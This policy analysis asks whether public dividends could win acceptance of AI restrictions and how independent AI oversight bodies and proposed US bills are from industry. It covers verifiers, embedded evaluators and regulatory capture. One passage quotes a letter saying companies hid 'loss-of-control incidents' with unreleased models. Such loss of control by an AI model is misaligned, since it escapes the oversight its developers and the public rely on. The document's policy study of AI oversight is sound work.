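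Even this popularity didn't fully protect the dividend. Goldsmith wrote in 2010 that no legislator would dare suggest a smaller one. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, cutting the payment from $2,052 to $1,022. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division announced a payment of $1,200 for this year, including $200 of energy relief, in *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The basic $1,000 is the same as last year's, which Sabbatini, in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, describes as the lowest ever after inflation.

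### Whether the dividend made oil rules acceptable

There is no good evidence that the dividend makes Alaskans more willing to accept oil regulation. Researchers have found signs that it raised voter turnout, but turnout does not measure acceptance of regulation. Goldsmith notes that very few people have studied the dividend's effects, partly because almost everyone receives it, which leaves no comparison group. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Program* (2011) adds that Alaskans see the dividend as a way to share public wealth, so its other social and political effects have drawn little interest.

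The Economic Security Project's *Alaska Statewide Voter Telephone Survey* (2017) doesn't answer the question either. Its draft questionnaire asks people to choose between halving the dividend and cutting tax credits for oil companies. Their answers would show who they think should cover a budget shortfall, but not whether they think a regulator was right to stop a company from drilling.

Paying a dividend might even work against regulation. Goldsmith observes that the dividend instantly created a constituency for the fund, because people defend a source of their income. If a government paid every citizen a share of AI companies' profits, blocking a profitable model would cost them all money. People who hadn't cared how the company did might start to side with it against the regulator.

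Alaska's design reduces this risk. The fund holds many kinds of assets, so a ban on new drilling would hardly change next year's payment. The dividend is also based on a five-year average, so if the fund's earnings fell by 10% in a single year, the next dividend would fall by only 2%. Alaskans would lose just as much in total, but the loss would be spread over five years, making them less likely to blame a particular decision. An AI dividend from a similarly broad fund would give the public less reason to oppose safety rules than one that depended on the profits of three or four developers.

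### Why some payments won more support than others

The schemes differ in several ways at once, so a comparison can only suggest which differences matter.

| Scheme | How people benefit | Did people notice or believe it? | Who bears the direct cost | Acceptance of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland's fishing fee | Through the public budget | No separate payment to notice | Quota holders | Only 14% satisfied with the quotas in 2021 |
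| Swiss carbon rebate | Discount on health insurance | 85% didn't know about it | Users of heating fuel | Slightly higher among people told about it |
| Canadian carbon rebate | Tax credit, later a quarterly payment | 55% in Ontario knew in 2019 | Users of fuel | No clear gain; the charge ended in 2025 |
| French proposal | Yearly payment | Only 14% expected to gain | Users of fuel | 10% approved |
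| Alaska's dividend | Yearly payment | Yes | Mostly oil companies | Nobody has measured it |

Sharing failed in Switzerland partly because people didn't notice it, and in France because they didn't believe in it. Canada had both problems. But the experiments suggest that fixing these problems would have had a limited effect, since telling people about their rebates helped a little in Switzerland and had no measurable effect in Canada.

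Paying people automatically seems to make a scheme less visible. Swiss residents get their discount automatically, and most don't know it exists. Alaskans must apply every year. The amount is then announced, and they receive it as a lump sum in the autumn, when shops compete for the money. A government could pay everyone automatically and still send the money separately, on a fixed date and under a clear name.

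Timing also affects trust. The French government raised the tax for years before anyone offered a dividend, so people had already seen where the money went. Alaskans had received 28 dividends by the time Goldsmith wrote, and he found that they trusted the fund's management. An independent state corporation invests the money, which may help, although politicians still decide how much to pay out. Paying an AI dividend before imposing a burdensome restriction on users would at least give people some evidence that the payments were real.

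The most important difference may be who gives something up. Alaskans receive money that comes mainly from oil companies and don't have to change how they live. Canadian drivers paid the tax every time they filled the tank, and the rebate returned their own money. The popularity of Alaska's dividend is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a payment that came with a policy that restricted them.

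A carbon tax raises the money that the government returns to the public. Blocking an AI model or requiring an identity check raises none, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a tax on AI profits. People might then see no connection between the payment and the rule. The harm would also be harder to compensate. A driver can compare a fuel bill with a rebate, but someone who has to upload a passport or lose a tool they rely on at work may not think of the loss in dollars.

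## How independent current and proposed AI oversight bodies are from industry

Payments have rarely persuaded people to accept a burden, so an AI oversight body would probably have to earn acceptance through its conduct. That will be hard if people think it works for AI companies. The legal powers of today's bodies range from strong to none, but nearly all belong to a government department that also wants the AI industry to grow.

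### Three existing bodies and one proposal

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024 against developers of general-purpose models. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the office and can formally warn it about a dangerous model. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but don't regulate them.

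Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organisations" to check the largest developers. The table uses the July version. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

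| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | FRONTIER's Under Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leader | European Commission | Science and technology department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Who pays | EU budget | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, with fees from large developers |
| Conflicts of interest | EU staff rules; panel members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests | Civil service rules | Federal ethics law | Federal ethics law; verifiers must show independence from industry |
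| Moves to industry | Senior officials can't lobby former colleagues for a year | Some leavers need approval for up to two years | Senior officials face a one-year limit on lobbying their old department | The same for officials |
| Who is consulted | Forum of business, civil society and academics | No general duty | No general duty | Anyone may comment on proposed rules |
| Published reasons | Must give the company reasons; confidentiality limits publication | Publishes some results by choice | Publishes some results by choice | Redacted audits are public; emergency orders go to Congress |
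| Who can appeal | Mainly the developer, in the EU courts | No binding decisions to appeal | No binding decisions to appeal | The developer, at a hearing and then in court |
| What it can compel | Documents, access to models, restrictions, recalls and fines | Nothing | Nothing | Audits and incident reports; the Secretary can suspend a model |

An oversight body without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill. If a developer dislikes the UK AI Security Institute's findings, it can give the institute less access next time, and the institute can do little about it. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

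The formal position can also be misleading. A June 2026 executive order made federal reviews of new American models voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If that is right, the government already has something like a veto, but no law specifies when it must give reasons or who can challenge its decisions. Trahan has called the existing arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

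### What FRONTIER would have changed in June

Anthropic says the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no details of the security concern. Under July's FRONTIER bill, an emergency order would have to state its basis, what it restricts and what would end it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

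This would be much fairer to Anthropic but would do less for its customers, because the summary mentions a right to a hearing only for the developer. Congress would receive each order, but the summary doesn't mention releasing the orders to the public. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5 might still have to rely on the company's explanation.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Officials concerned about lesser risks might still use export law without following this procedure.

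### Regulators inside departments that promote AI

The Commerce Secretary would appoint FRONTIER's Under Secretary, and the Commerce Department's main job is to help American business. The AI Office has a similar problem because it enforces the AI Act and also runs programmes to get more European companies using AI. The British institute belongs to the department responsible for attracting AI investment. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power.

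Combining regulation with industry promotion matters most when the regulator can block something. A testing institute can report an awkward result and leave the decision to someone else, but an Under Secretary who wanted to stop a profitable model would have to persuade a boss who is also responsible for exports and growth. The three bills now before Congress would all put their regulator in the Commerce Department, perhaps because CAISI is already there and creating a new agency was politically difficult. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that less than three months before the June draft that became FRONTIER, the White House had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI".

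An oversight body's independence also depends on its funding. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year plus fees, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary*. FRONTIER's strictest duties apply to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and $100 million is about 3% of that yearly amount. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists what the Under Secretary would have to do, including writing all the required regulations within 180 days.

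A regulator that can't keep up with the industry has to rely on the industry's own information, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposal to require developers to pass an assessment before release, arguing that the requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

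### Who does the testing

The bills differ most in who would examine the models.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before a release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |
| Main sponsor | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats and a Republican |

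The case for private verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test AI models well. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government can't simply fund CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that verifiers should compete and answer for real-world results. The Institute for Security and Technology is more sceptical. It thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

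An overseer's independence also depends on who pays it. Under FRONTIER, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier. If a verifier had five clients of equal size, upsetting one of them could cost it a fifth of its income. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan looked at a similar arrangement among 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered.

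The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A company and the auditor that checks whether it follows its own safety plan couldn't have a financial interest in each other, apart from the auditor's fee. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had checked turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. Congress's own auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. The bill lacks the main feature of the Indian experiment, in which someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

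Federal ethics law bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so it would cover SAFE's evaluators if the government employed them. It wouldn't normally cover a private verifier's staff, so a bill that relies on private verifiers has to include its own conflict-of-interest rules.

### Evaluators inside the companies

SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company released them or even used them internally. Early access matters because some of the most worrying behaviour happens before release. Civil society groups complained in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". An outside tester who gets a finished model for two weeks would miss most of these incidents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit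 on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", although his own bill relies on outside organisations.

Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers risk starting to think like them. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its bank supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who were too deferential to the banks and a culture that discouraged staff from speaking up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants but limits how long they can stay at the same one, so that they don't become too attached to it.

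AI evaluators based at a company would also know that it could hire them at several times their salary. Research is mixed on whether such prospects make officials lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that American bank regulators left for private jobs more often when enforcement was tougher, which doesn't fit the idea that officials earn those jobs by being lenient. Perhaps banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when the rules are strict.

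Banning AI oversight bodies from hiring people from AI companies would make the bodies very hard to staff, because few people outside those companies know how to test the most advanced models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Work history alone may not show whether an evaluator is independent of industry.

The public would also find it hard to judge embedded evaluators, because people can't watch them work and, if nothing goes wrong, can't tell whether they were effective or just friendly to the company. Reports of disagreements between evaluators and companies would help, and so would legal protection for anyone who reveals that managers ignored a warning. But the July version of FRONTIER dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

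### Do safety rules protect the leading firms?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that was damaging start-ups. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in 2023, comparing AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition out of conviction and the bootleggers who supported it because it kept legal competitors away.

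Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million, and the start-up may give up. The large company could then gain more from losing a competitor than it spent on the audit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week after Sacks's accusation. He pointed out that the company had supported a Californian law, SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to developers with annual revenue below $500 million. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because so many of them are its customers. This second argument is a good reply to the claim about start-ups, but a weaker one to the claim about competition, since a company's customers aren't usually its rivals. Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups, had his own stake in the dispute.

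FRONTIER's exemptions also make the simple version of the charge hard to defend. A developer would need an annual audit only if, over three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The smallest company covered averages about $333 million a year in AI spending, so a $10 million audit would add about 3%. A developer would have to hire a verifier only once it reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. However, a developer of any income would have to publish a report on its model's risks if the model used enough computing power.

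A year after Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation for selfish reasons, the company faced the complaint that it wanted too little. Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than under existing law. Both critics could be partly right if Anthropic likes rules that burden others but dislikes rules that burden itself, but the draft is hard to reconcile with the view that it simply wants the strictest law possible.

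OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed too. It advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but Time reported that same year that it had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act.

Researchers who study industry influence seem to worry more about weak rules than about rules that block competitors. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 lobbying and similar advocacy, and ten influence over academic research. The experts were mainly concerned that the industry would prevent regulation, weaken it or direct it towards some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions rather than measured effects, but they suggest that abandoning safety rules to avoid regulatory capture could give much of the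 industry what it wants.

### Telling a protective rule from a self-serving one

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence about the rule, because a company can support a good law for a bad reason. Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires evidence about the rule itself and how it came about.

Exemptions for small developers are ambiguous evidence. They weaken the claim that large firms are shutting out competitors, but they may also leave a real risk uncovered, because a rule meant to prevent disasters should cover models according to how dangerous they are, regardless of the developer's size. A requirement that has little to do with danger and that only the leading firms can meet would be more suspicious, such as a rule that every licensed developer must already employ 500 safety staff.

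Companies' private requests to lawmakers are better evidence of their motives than their public statements. If a leading developer supported mandatory testing in a speech, then asked lawmakers to accept its existing tests as sufficient while requiring newcomers to start from scratch, that would be strong evidence of a self-serving rule. If it asked for the same tests to apply to everyone, including its own unreleased models, self-interest would look like a weaker explanation. Leaks like the one in October are an unreliable way to learn what companies request, but a law could require legislators or the regulator to publish the drafts that companies send them.

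Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, share prices are another way to test whether a rule shields leading AI companies from rivals. If Anthropic's shares rose relative to the market whenever a strict bill became more likely to pass, investors would be betting that the bill helps the company. But this wouldn't prove that the bill was a barrier to rivals, because a rule that prevented a catastrophe would also protect the company's value. Comparing the shares of smaller competitors would help distinguish the two explanations. A protective rule could raise everyone's shares by making the whole industry safer, while a barrier should help the leaders and hurt the challengers.

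After a few years, researchers could also check whether the rule had prevented harm and whether fewer new developers had appeared than in similar places without it. Training costs would complicate the comparison of developer numbers because they already keep most newcomers out.

A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. The industry's response to FRONTIER's June draft shows how hard it is to infer motives from support or opposition. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft. The industry groups' opposition suggests that it didn't favour AI companies, but such groups have large and small members, and they may oppose a bill simply to get a better one.

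The public probably won't examine any of this evidence closely. Verasight found that many Americans already suspect that the rules AI companies propose are self-serving. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say they are seeking further input from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), which may not ease that suspicion. Their statement doesn't mention consulting users or workers, although the Belgian experiment suggests that including citizen groups would make the process look fairer.

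### Plans to share the gains

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI creates. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how much anyone would pay into the fund and suggested that governments and AI companies work this out together.

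Bernie Sanders's plan would move half of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund. In 2025, Amodei suggested a much less demanding measure, in which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models and redistribute it.

None of these plans puts a safety regulator in charge of the money or makes payments depend on the regulator's decisions. OpenAI's paper also discusses audits of the most powerful models and a stronger CAISI, but as separate ideas. FRONTIER's nine sections contain no dividend, and neither the sponsors' summary of SAFE nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions one. The civil society letter covers only safety standards, independent audits and state laws, even though one of its signatories, Economic Security Project Action, belongs to a movement for guaranteed income.

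FRONTIER brings the gains from AI into its safety decisions in one place. Under its July text, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The text doesn't specify whose benefits count. A model that would produce $20 billion of benefits and has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. But if $15 billion of the benefits are profits for the developer's owners, everyone else gains $5 billion and bears most of the $10 billion in expected damage. Someone who resents the gains going to a few could reasonably call that decision unfair, even if the verifier calculated everything correctly.

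### Should a regulator also share the money?

One argument for having the same law or body regulate AI and collect some of its gains is that people could see both users and companies contributing. If people want others to do their share, as Margaret Levi argued, a law that restricted users and taxed AI profits would at least require something of both. Another argument, for licensing, is that if MONITOR's approvals proved slow or expensive, the government's decision would raise the value of companies that already had them, as happened with Iceland's quota holders. The public would then have a good claim to some of that extra value, and the licensing body would be the natural place to collect it.

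The main argument for keeping the fund separate from the regulator is that a regulator shouldn't lose money by doing its job. Suppose blocking a model reduced a developer's value by $100 billion. A fund with half the stock would lose $50 billion, or about $190 for each of America's roughly 260 million adults. If the same agency managed the fund and approved models, its staff would be under pressure to approve this one. A levy like Amodei's creates much less pressure. If blocking the model reduced the developer's revenue by $10 billion, a 3% levy would bring in $300 million less, or a little over $1 per adult.

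Stock also usually comes with votes. A public fund with half the votes might be able to stop a dangerous model from inside the company, without a regulator. But the government would then be an owner of the firms it is supposed to regulate, and their smaller rivals would have a new reason to suspect that the rules weren't neutral.

The conflict comes mostly from having one agency handle both safety and the money, so a single law could avoid it by giving the money to a separate fund with no say over safety. The fund and the safety rules would still depend on each other politically. Voters might turn against the safety rules too if they came to see the dividend as a bribe or if a later government cut it.

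A combined law would also take longer to pass. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER ran to 269 pages and covered the workforce, education and research as well as catastrophic risks, though it contained no dividend. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the part about overseeing the most powerful models.
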